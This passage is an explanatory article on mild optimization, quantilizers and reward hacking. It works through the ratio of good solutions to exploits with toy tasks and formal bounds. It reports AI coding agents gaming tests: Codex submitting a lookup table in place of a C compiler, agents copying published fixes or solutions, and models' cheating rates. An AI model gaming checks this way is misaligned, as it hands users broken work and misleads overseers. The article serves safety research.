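# How the density of exploits decides whether mild optimization is safe

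## Proxy rewards, exploits and mild optimization

Mild optimization means using a score to improve on a system's ordinary behaviour without maximizing that score. AI safety researchers became interested in it because the scores developers use to train and select AI systems are imperfect. An output can earn a very high score by exploiting an imperfection, and a system that looks for the highest score may choose that output. Whether a milder system avoids it depends largely on how common such outputs are among all those that score well.

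### Why developers optimize a proxy

Suppose a company wants a robot to keep a house clean. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) points out that nobody has an objective measure of cleanliness, so someone has to build a substitute from sensor readings or a supervisor's ratings. This substitute is the proxy reward, the score that the system optimizes. The true value is how good an output really is. An output is anything a system produces, such as an answer, a program or a course of action.

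According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), developers of language models don't optimize true value directly because people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because properties like truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm. They use proxies instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Its prediction serves as the proxy reward. Comparisons are popular because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For programming and mathematics, developers can instead use an automatic checker, such as a suite of tests that a program must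 pass.

A checker covers less than a model of human taste, although it looks more trustworthy. It rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the system reached it. Wang and colleagues describe both kinds of proxy as lossy compression, because many different outputs receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument might score the same, in which case optimizing the score does not favor the proof.

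### A compiler that compiles nothing

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 programming tasks to measure how far a proxy can diverge from the real goal. Each task has two test suites. The coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises code by itself) has access only to the first suite, which tests the required features one at a time. The hidden second suite tests the same features in combination, as a real user would use them, and adds no requirements. The pass rate on the visible tests is the proxy reward, and the pass rate on the hidden tests is an imperfect measure of true value, since no finite set of tests can certify that a program is correct.

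One task was to write a C compiler, which translates source code in the language C into instructions a machine can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The program it submitted computed a fingerprint of its input, looked that up in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The surrounding search procedure, which favours candidates with higher visible scores, selected the table.

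The table is an exploit, meaning an output with a high proxy reward but a low true value. A good solution is high on both. The genuine compiler was neither, because its proxy reward was middling. The task does have good solutions, since Zhao and colleagues supply a reference program that passes every test in both suites.

This definition does not require an intention to cheat. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query, with no shared record of tables and columns. One such program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not count this as deliberate hacking, and they found such failures far more common than deliberate exploits. The distinction hardly matters to a user who needs a working database. Whether the program counts as an exploit under this definition depends on where someone sets the cutoffs for a high proxy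 reward and a low true value, including whether 35% is low.

Someone also has to decide what true value includes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents that, when asked to fix a bug, retrieve the original developers' fix from the project's history. The retrieved code may well be correct, and it would also pass hidden tests. Retrieving it is an exploit only if the developer cares how the agent obtained the fix, as someone trying to train or measure debugging skill would.

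### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

The law leaves open how much targeting it takes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied that question with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments cost too much to collect at every step, so they used the score from one large reward model instead and called it the "gold" reward. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimized against these proxies. At first the gold reward rose along with the proxy reward, but later it fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The later regime, in which more optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the true value, is called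 overoptimization. The earlier regime matters just as much here, because it shows that some optimization against a flawed score can be worthwhile.

One explanation for the turn is that a proxy tends to be accurate for ordinary outputs and inaccurate for unusual ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking, the common name for optimization that ends in exploits. In its definition, the proxy correlates with the true reward under a "base policy", and the correlation breaks down under optimization. Using this idea requires a description of ordinary behaviour and a measure of how far optimization has moved from it.

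### The base distribution and KL divergence

The base distribution, also called the base policy or reference policy, is the distribution over outputs before any optimization. For a language model, it consists of the model's ordinary samples, in which some answers to a question come up often, others rarely and some almost never. For a system that imitates people, it could be the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. Optimization shifts probability from some of these outputs to others.

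Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far an optimized distribution has moved from the base distribution. For each output, take the probability after optimization, divide it by the probability before, and take the natural logarithm. Then average the results, weighting each output by its probability after optimization. In symbols, with p for the base distribution and π for the optimized one:

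KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/p(x))

The unit is the nat. If optimization changes nothing, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0.

Suppose a model's programs pass their tests 10% of the time, and training raises this to 50% without changing the relative probabilities among the passing programs or among the failing ones. Each passing program becomes 5 times as likely. The total probability of the failing programs falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so each becomes about 0.56 times as likely. The divergence is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.56, or about 0.51 nats. If training had raised the pass rate to 100% in the same way, the divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

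These figures would be the same whether the passing programs were all genuine or all lookup tables, because KL divergence measures only how far a distribution has moved, not whether it moved towards anything good.

### What full maximization does with a rare exploit

A full maximizer returns the output with the highest proxy reward, however unlikely that output is under the base distribution, as long as its probability isn't zero. If that output is an exploit, the maximizer returns an exploit every time.

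Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of a million programs. One is a lookup table that scores 99%, and none of the others scores above 98%. A single sample from the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being the table, but a maximizer always returns it, at a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If the table were one in a billion, the divergence would rise to 20.7 nats and the maximizer would still return it. If the top-scoring program were genuine, full maximization would be safe even with thousands of exploits scoring just below it, because the maximizer returns only the top-scoring program.

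Everitt and colleagues proved a result of this type for agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. In some states, called corrupt, the reward the agent observes differs from the true one. The assumptions favor the agent. Only a limited number of states can be corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the states that might be corrupt offer at least half of the maximum true reward. Even so, with as few as two states open to corruption, there are sets of possible environments in which an agent that maximizes observed reward does almost as badly as possible. Its average loss per step, compared with an agent that knows the environment, approaches 1 − 1/N of the maximum reward, where N is the number of states that might be corrupt. For a thousand such states, that is 99.9%. An agent that treats observed reward as evidence and maximizes its best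 estimate of true reward can do no better if it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

This is a worst case, because the corruption is exactly where the maximizer ends up. It is less contrived than it sounds, since an error that inflates an output's score also raises its rank. Everitt and colleagues recall a well-known example from 2016, in which a program trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and got a high score while losing every race.

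Real systems cannot rank every possible output, so they only approach full maximization as they search longer. The evidence on longer search is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, more steps gave agents more chances both to improve genuine programs and to find exploits. The gap between visible and hidden scores did not close, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

### Repairing the score or easing off

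Improving the proxy can help, but it did not reliably remove the problem when Zhao and colleagues tried it. They added visible tests that combine features, as the hidden tests do. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a perfect repair. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when a system may adopt any policy, including random mixtures of behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. The condition is very strict, though, because a proxy fails it if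 any change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward, even if no practical method would ever reach the policies involved.

Mild optimization makes use of that gap between what exists and what a method reaches. It leaves the proxy somewhat flawed and optimizes it less hard. *Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without going on to maximize "the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score". The system's search has to be mild, and a modest goal is not enough, because a hard optimizer with the same goal could still use enormous resources to raise its probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

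*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A system that looks for good strategies, rather than the best possible, seems less likely to find extraordinary ones. MIRI acknowledges that this reduces the benefits of a very capable system along with the risks.

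### Four ways to optimize mildly

Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base distribution, such as the best 10%. A satisficer accepts any output whose score meets a fixed threshold, but the rule does not specify which acceptable output it chooses.

Best-of-n sampling, a common practice with language models, draws n outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) says the method's weak point is that the reward model is accurate only on typical samples. KL-regularized reinforcement learning instead trains the model itself to maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base distribution. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point and exploiting weaknesses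 in the reward model.

Selecting among a model's outputs without changing the model does not by itself protect against exploits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, output selection and prompt revision, and finds that all three can exploit an evaluator's mistakes, although where the scoring error occurs changes which behaviour each method favours.

A mild optimizer samples from many high-scoring outputs instead of taking the single best one, so its safety depends on how many of those outputs are exploits. Everitt and colleagues expect random choice among high-reward states to help when those states greatly outnumber the corrupt ones. In the example of the million programs, a random pick from the best-scoring 1% would return the lookup table once in ten thousand times. But if 99% of the programs in that top 1% were lookup tables, a random pick would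 almost always return one, and mild optimization would help very little.

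## The ratio of good solutions to exploits

When a developer picks at random among the outputs that score above a threshold, the chance of getting an exploit depends only on the ratio of exploits to good solutions among them.

### Three classes of output

Call the threshold t, and sort everything the base distribution can produce into three classes: good solutions and exploits, which both score at least t, and ordinary outputs, which score below it. Let g(t) be the probability that one draw from the base distribution is a good solution, and let e(t), the exploit density, be the probability that it is an exploit. The good-to-exploit ratio is

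ρ(t) = g(t)/e(t)

A draw scores at least t with probability g + e. If the developer keeps drawing until one does, that output is an exploit with probability

e/(g + e) = 1/(1 + ρ)

At a ratio of 1, half of such picks are exploits. At a ratio of 99, one in a hundred is.

This three-class model simplifies true value to either high or low, so the ratio depends on the cutoff between them. The ratio also depends on the threshold t, because a stricter threshold may remove good solutions faster than exploits, or the reverse.

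Everitt and colleagues used the same arithmetic in 2017 for agents that choose among states. If M states show a high reward and at most q of them are corrupt, a random choice among the M avoids the corrupt ones with probability at least 1 − q/M. When exactly q are corrupt and the rest are good, ρ is (M − q)/q, so 1/(1 + ρ) equals q/M. An agent that chooses at random among states above a suitable reward threshold loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward per step if at most 0.1% of all states are corrupt, in a setting where a maximizer can lose nearly all of it.

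### Two example tasks

Consider two invented tasks with equally common good solutions. In Task B, exploits are a hundred times as common as in Task A.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Good solutions, g | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Exploits, e | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ratio, ρ | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that a random high-scoring output is an exploit | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 11 |

A single unfiltered sample is rarely an exploit in either task. Discarding the low-scoring outputs makes every remaining output more probable. The amplification, which is the factor by which a method raises an output's probability, is 1/(g + e) here, or about 100 in Task A and 91 in Task B. It is the same for good solutions and exploits, so filtering by score at this threshold makes both more likely without changing the ratio between them.

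A developer who looked only at how often the method succeeds would hardly notice the difference between the tasks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for drawing N independent outputs and submitting a random one of those that a verifier, such as a test suite, accepts. In terms of the ratio, the developer submits a good solution with probability

ρ/(1 + ρ) × (1 − (1 − g − e)^N)

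The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts any output. With 100 samples, the formula gives a success rate of 63% for Task A and 61% for Task B. The chance of submitting an exploit is about 0.06% in Task A and 6% in Task B. Drawing more samples raises the success rate in Task B towards a limit of 10/11, because one in eleven accepted outputs is an exploit.

### Ranking, harm and usefulness

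Many systems submit the top-scoring output instead of a random accepted one, so it matters whether exploits outscore good solutions. Iyengar shows that as the number of samples grows, the success rate approaches the share of good solutions at the top of the score range. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted outputs, so it has to be measured. If every exploit in Task A outscores every good solution, a long enough search will end in an exploit, even though good solutions are 1,000 times as common. The same search is safe even in Task B if every good solution outscores every exploit.

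The ratio also doesn't measure how much damage an exploit does. Expected harm is the probability of an exploit multiplied by its severity. Suppose an exploit in Task B wastes one hour of work, while an exploit in Task A destroys data that took 1,000 hours to collect. The expected loss from a random high-scoring output is then about five minutes in Task B and an hour in Task A.

If a good solution has a value of 1 and an exploit does harm c, a random high-scoring output has an expected value of (ρ − c)/(1 + ρ). This is positive only if ρ is greater than c. Task B stops being worthwhile once the harm from an exploit is more than ten times the value of a good solution, and for Task A the threshold is 1,000 times.

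Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this trade-off on short programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They generated 200 programs per problem with each model, accepted the first program that passed the usual unit tests, and checked it against a much larger suite. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost between 0 and 8. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model, the best number could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one.

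More attempts can lower the average payoff across a set of problems, even though an extra attempt never lowers the expected payoff on a single problem with ρ above c. This is because the problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, and a larger share of their passing programs are wrong. A developer who knows only the average ratio across a set of tasks may therefore accept outputs on tasks where the expected payoff is negative.

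A high ratio is of little use if g is tiny. With g at one in a billion and e at one in a trillion, ρ is 1,000, as in Task A, but a developer would need about a billion samples to find one good solution. An average g can mislead too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts each. Iyengar puts the figure at 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

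### No ratio belongs to a task alone

The densities g and e are probabilities under a base distribution, so Task B's ratio of 10 depends on the generator as well as the task. If the base distribution were random strings of characters, for instance, hardly any output would be a working program and g would be close to zero.

The ratio of good solutions to exploits varies widely between real generators. Stroebl and colleagues compared models on the same problems and tests, and found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. In many cases, a weak model's passing programs were correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, so the weak model could not match the strong model's single-attempt accuracy however many programs it sampled.

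Those models date from 2024, but recent ones differ too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often 20 models cheat in the same 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Agents Cheat Far Less Than Competitors* (2026). These figures are closer to e than to ρ because they don't include how often each model succeeded honestly.

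Changing the prompt also changes the base distribution. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the baseline prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online, so there were about 1.7 legitimate passes for each one that involved cheating. The strictest prompt included a list of prohibited behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% under the baseline prompt to 8.5% under the strictest, though four models cheated more.

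Some definitions of reward hacking depend on a base distribution in the same way. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) follows *Correlated Proxies* in calling it reward hacking when a policy earns less true reward than a reference policy. The same behaviour could therefore count as reward hacking relative to one reference policy and as an improvement over a worse one.

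### Counting states, actions and plans

The ratio also depends on what counts as one outcome. Everitt and colleagues give an example with n actions. One action leads to an uncorrupted state that gives slightly less than the maximum reward. The other n − 1 actions all lead to a single corrupt state, where the agent observes the maximum reward but the true reward is zero. ρ is 1 if we count states, since one is good and the other is an exploit, but it is 1/999 if we count actions and n is 1,000. An agent that picks randomly between the two states fails half the time, while one that picks randomly among the actions fails almost every time.

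The same problem affects whole policies. If many routes pass through one corrupt state, choosing randomly among high-scoring policies may only select between different ways of exploiting the same error. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues propose sampling among policies that collect their rewards from separate sets of states. Their procedure requires estimating the value of every possible policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

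Someone free to choose the generator and to split or merge outcomes could obtain almost any ratio for a task. If that freedom were unlimited, no measured ratio could show that a method was safe.

### When a language model supplies the distribution

A working generator removes much of this freedom. Once a developer fixes the model, prompt, tools and sampling settings, every output has a definite probability. Splitting a program with a 1% probability into a thousand versions with different variable names leaves their total probability at 1%. The densities g and e are then frequencies that the developer can try to estimate by sampling and checking outputs.

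*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes one way to get such a distribution. A developer trains a language model on human writing and prompts it to continue as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model's answers then approximate what such a person might do.

A definite distribution can still be a bad one. According to the post, the model might imitate someone who merely believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person makes both useful and harmful answers more likely, and the harmful ones could include a well-meant biological invention that makes engineered pandemics easier. Selecting very rare outputs is also dangerous because they may come from a character unlike any human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. If so, the ratio of good solutions to exploits measured among common high-scoring outputs will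 not hold among the rare ones.

The severity of exploits matters here too. A commenter on the post pointed out that the safety guarantee for this kind of sampling requires a limit on how far an output's proxy reward can exceed its true value. Without that limit, even a very rare exploit can make the expected harm arbitrarily large. The post's author doubted that useful limits exist.

### How softer optimization tolerates a flawed score

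In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen asks how accurate a score has to be for a given amount of optimization. Gillen argues that a maximizer needs an almost perfect specification of value, because it seeks out the policy whose value the proxy overestimates most. Softer, or milder, optimization makes the target bigger, meaning that more specifications, including imperfect ones, lead to acceptable results.

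In a simple version of the argument, proxy reward and true value both run from 0 to 1 and differ by at most k on average over the base distribution. If a method never multiplies any output's probability by more than 1/q, at worst it raises the probability of the outputs with the largest errors by that full factor, so the average error after optimization is at most k/q. A developer who can tolerate an average error of 0.1 needs a proxy with an average error of at most 0.01 to draw from the top 10% of outputs by proxy reward, and at most 0.0001 to draw from the top 0.1%. Many proxies meet the looser requirement but not the stricter one.

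In Task B, this bound matches the exploit probability exactly. Suppose exploits have a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0, and the proxy is accurate for everything else. The average error over the base distribution, k, is then e, or 0.001. If we draw from everything above the threshold, q is g + e, or 0.011, so k/q is 1/11.

Gillen's full argument replaces the single score with a probability distribution φ over possible value functions, which can be confident about some policies and unsure about others. The developer tests φ on ordinary behaviour and obtains a bound B on its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the density that φ assigns to the true value. After optimization to a distribution p, the true value function must still belong to the set

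G(p) = {V : E_p[−ln φ(V(π)|π)] + C ≤ (B + C)/q}

Here V is a candidate value function, π is a policy drawn from p, and C is a constant that keeps the error term from going below zero. Harder optimization makes q smaller, which enlarges G(p) by adding value functions under which p does badly. Softer optimization shrinks the set, so the developer can accept a larger B. Gillen's agent finds the worst value function in G(p) for each p, then chooses the p with the best worst case. In Gillen's toy examples, this p often draws at random from the top-scoring policies, but sometimes it also excludes the very highest scorers because their estimates are too noisy.

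With this approach, evidence about the proxy determines how hard to optimize, so nobody has to guess a safe setting. But the bound can be very loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a classifier whose estimated error was 1.8%. An agent that relied on a bound this loose would be much more cautious than necessary. Gillen also concedes that the method limits what a system can do, which will tempt developers to bypass it.

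Testing on ordinary behaviour also cannot cover situations that have what Gillen calls "literally zero measure" in the training distribution. They contribute nothing to the average error there, however badly the proxy misjudges them, so the bound provides little information once they arise in deployment. One commenter added that a long plan can be very unlikely as a whole even if each action in it is likely. A method that doubles the probability of each of 20 successive actions makes the whole plan about a million times as likely.

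Gillen later worked on the question with a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023) argues that soft optimization is justified only for agents with mistaken beliefs. An agent with correct beliefs about how scores relate to true value would do best by maximizing expected true value, because it would already discount suspicious scores. The team doubts that any real agent could have such beliefs, since the best actions usually lie where designers have little data about true value. Their simulated example showed that an agent with only an estimate of the correct beliefs can still choose actions with inflated scores. They had not yet tested whether soft optimization would do better.

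## Quantilizers and satisficers

A quantilizer limits how much more likely it can make any output than the base distribution does. This caps the probability of an exploit, even if the developer does not know which outputs are exploits. A satisficer only requires a high enough score, so its safety depends on how it picks among the outputs that qualify.

### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor's quantilizer takes a base distribution, a proxy reward and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the outputs by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches q. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, it simply samples from the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that can only choose outputs the base distribution might produce.

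The fraction q refers to probability, not to the number of outputs. Suppose the best, second-best and third-best plans have base probabilities of 2%, 5% and 13%. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the top 10 percentage points of probability, which are all 7 from the first two plans and 3 from the third. Dividing by 0.1 gives final probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The first two plans become 10 times as likely, the third becomes about 2.3 times as likely, and every other plan has a probability of zero.

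### Why expected cost grows by at most 1/q

In this procedure, no output ends up with more than 1/q times its base probability. With p for the base distribution and Q for the quantilizer's:

Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q

Let c(x) be the hidden cost of output x, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all outputs gives

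Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(x)c(x)

The left side is the expected cost of quantilizing, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of a single draw from the base distribution. According to MIRI, drawing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of relying on the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The developer needs to know only that none of the costs is negative, not how large they are.

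To get a probability from this, let the cost be 1 for an exploit and 0 for anything else. The expected cost under the base distribution is then the exploit density e, so a quantilizer returns an exploit with probability at most e/q. This guarantee weakens as exploits become more common in the base distribution. If actions drawn from that distribution lead to a disaster once in ten thousand times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one as often as once in a hundred.

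Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy reward of any method whose expected cost stays within 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost function. This limit is the same as capping each output's probability at p(x)/q, because if a method exceeded the cap on one output, a cost function that put all of the cost on that output would break the limit. The method with the highest expected proxy reward under the cap gives the top-ranked output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

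The theorem assumes a single decision, a base distribution whose expected cost is acceptable, and no knowledge of which actions are costly. It compares how much proxy reward different methods can obtain under the same guarantee, so another method may return fewer exploits than a quantilizer on a given task. A developer who knows something about the exploits, such as that they tend to have the highest scores, may be able to do better.

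### Choosing q in Tasks A and B

In both example tasks, one output in 100 is a good solution. Exploits are one output in 100,000 in Task A and one in 1,000 in Task B. Suppose every exploit outscores every good solution, which is the worst ordering for a quantilizer. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of outputs then picks an exploit with probability exactly e/q, where e is the fraction of outputs that are exploits. This probability reaches 100% once q falls to e.

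| Fraction kept, q | Task A: exploit | Task A: good solution | Task B: exploit | Task B: good solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.011 | 0.09% | 91% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01001 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With q = 0.1, about nine in ten of the outputs the quantilizer returns are ordinary and low-scoring. It does best on Task A at q = 0.01001, where it keeps all the high-scoring outputs and no others. Lowering q to 0.001 makes an exploit ten times as likely and slightly reduces the success rate.

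Useful values of q therefore lie between e, where only exploits remain, and g + e, where only high-scoring outputs remain. The upper end of this range is 1 + ρ times the lower end, a factor of 1,001 in Task A and 11 in Task B. If a developer mistakenly sets q to a hundredth of the upper end, the quantilizer still produces a good solution about 90% of the time in Task A, but it produces an exploit every time in Task B.

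The risk is lower under other orderings. If good solutions and exploits are mixed evenly throughout the high scores, the probability of an exploit stays at 1/(1 + ρ) however small q becomes. If every good solution outscores every exploit, a quantilizer with q no greater than g never returns an exploit.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. In Task A, quantilizing at q = 0.01001 raises both the success rate and the exploit rate about 100-fold, from 1% to 99.9% and from 0.001% to 0.1%. Most developers would accept that trade because exploits were rare to begin with. In Task B, a similar increase in power brings the exploit rate to 9%. The objection is strongest when ρ is low or when a single exploit would be a catastrophe.

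### Building a quantilizer from samples

*Quantilization*, a LessWrong wiki entry, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Commenters on a LessWrong post, *Explained simply quantilizers*, think someone could build one from a language model. The developer would sample many outputs, use a reward model's scores to estimate where the top fraction begins, then keep sampling until an output scores above that point. One commenter thinks this should not be hard but expects the results to be too poor to be useful.

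A simpler version draws one batch of outputs and picks at random from the best of them. The 1/q bound still holds exactly, even though the developer never learns the true ranking. Suppose the batch contains 1,000 samples and the system picks one of the top 10. An output x appears in the batch 1,000 × p(x) times on average, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. The final probability of x is therefore at most 100 × p(x), the same bound as for an ideal quantilizer with q = 0.01.

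The main drawback is the computation, since the developer generates 1,000 outputs and uses one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that the advantage over the base model is worth the extra computation.

### Why many mild steps can add up to hard optimization

The 1/q bound covers a single decision. If an agent quantilizes each of T decisions separately, the factors multiply, and a sequence of actions can become (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.5 and T = 20, this is the factor of about a million mentioned earlier.

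Suppose an exploit requires one particular choice at each of 20 steps. The base distribution makes each of these choices half the time, so it completes the exploit about once in a million attempts. If the required choice is also the top-scoring half at every step, an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.5 completes the exploit every time, even though none of its individual choices looks unusual.

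Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that keeps the top 90% of the probability at each of 500 tokens can make a complete answer almost 10^23 times more likely. To limit this factor to 100, it would have to keep the top 99.1% at every token.

The alternative is to rank complete plans and quantilize once. Taylor compares the two approaches with two independent games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution picks numbers uniformly. Quantilizing the games jointly with q = 1/8 keeps every pair of numbers whose sum is at least 1.5. Quantilizing each game separately with the same q keeps only pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875, which the base distribution produces with probability 1/64. If a hidden cost occurs only for those pairs, separate quantilizing multiplies the expected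 cost by 64 relative to the base distribution, and joint quantilizing multiplies it by 8.

Scoring complete plans can be much harder than scoring the next step, so it matters when quantilizing each step separately is good enough. This is safe if the total harm is the sum of the harm done at each step, because each term, and therefore the sum, grows by a factor of at most 1/q. If harm depends only on which states an agent visits, the worst-case harm grows with the largest factor by which the agent increases the time spent in any one state.

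Taylor also constructs a case in which harm depends on the whole sequence of actions. A trading system decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. No single trade is harmful, but one sequence of trades would start a dangerous AI. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that a developer cannot establish safety by checking each action separately.

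### When quantilizing beats imitating and maximizing

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true value into the proxy reward and an "implicit reward", which is everything the proxy leaves out, benefits as well as costs. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and their average implicit reward is at least −k. The reasoning is that a teacher who forgets to write a rule into the score will usually still follow it when demonstrating the task.

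The strategy with the best worst-case guarantee then depends on the limits of the implicit reward. U is the proxy reward, and E_Q and E_p are averages over the quantilizer's choices and the demonstrations, respectively.

| Limit on implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_p[U] − k |
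| No limit | Imitating | E_p[U] − k |

Taylor's setting is the top row with c = 0, where the proxy may miss costs but never benefits. If k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 10. Allowing hidden benefits of up to 2 raises this bound to 28, because benefits in most demonstrations can offset large costs in a few. For example, 90% of the demonstrations could have a hidden benefit of 2 and the other 10% a hidden cost of 28. The average implicit reward is −1, as required, but a quantilizer that keeps exactly the bad 10% loses 28.

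When losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, a quantilizer's worst case is a blend of the imitator's and the maximizer's worst cases, so it cannot do better than both. When neither has a limit, any departure from the demonstrations could be arbitrarily bad, because huge unseen benefits elsewhere might have offset the harm from the actions the system now chooses more often.

Carey also considers methods that add a bonus for imitation to the proxy reward and then choose the one action with the highest total. If the actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so these methods can choose one whose hidden harm is unlimited. Imitation protects against this only if the system keeps randomizing.

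Even in Taylor's setting, the designer has to choose q. A smaller q usually raises the proxy reward, but it also raises the possible hidden loss, k/q. Suppose the proxy in Task B gives 1 to every high-scoring output and 0 to the rest, and the quantilizer ranks exploits first among ties. Exploits are worth 0, so k is 0.001. The guaranteed true value is 0.01 for imitation, 0.10 at q = 0.1, 0.91 at q = 0.011 and 0 at q = 0.001. Carey's blog post *When to use quantilization* (2019) concludes that quantilizing is worthwhile when there is a "sweet spot" of actions that are fairly common and much better than average, and that imitation is best otherwise.

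Carey doubts that the limits hold for a fully autonomous system, whose actions could have enormous good or bad effects far in the future. MIRI reports the same weakness in Taylor's analysis: quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. The large harms and benefits may cancel out in ordinary behaviour, while a quantilizer amplifies the harms and loses the benefits.

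For narrower tasks, Carey thinks quantilizing could work if doing somewhat better than a human is enough, the score and demonstrations together cover everything important, and the system does not make large unseen benefits rarer. The proxy reward must also rise steeply enough to justify quantilizing instead of simply imitating humans.

People can undermine the guarantee by reacting to the selection rule. In the comments on the post, Carey discusses a school that hires at random from teachers above a performance threshold. This works if the amount of counterfeit performance among teachers is fixed. If teachers know the rule and all inflate their students' test scores as much as they can, nothing limits the counterfeit performance in the base distribution.

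### Three video games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated leg has to stay upright and travel forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true value was that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely and earn points.

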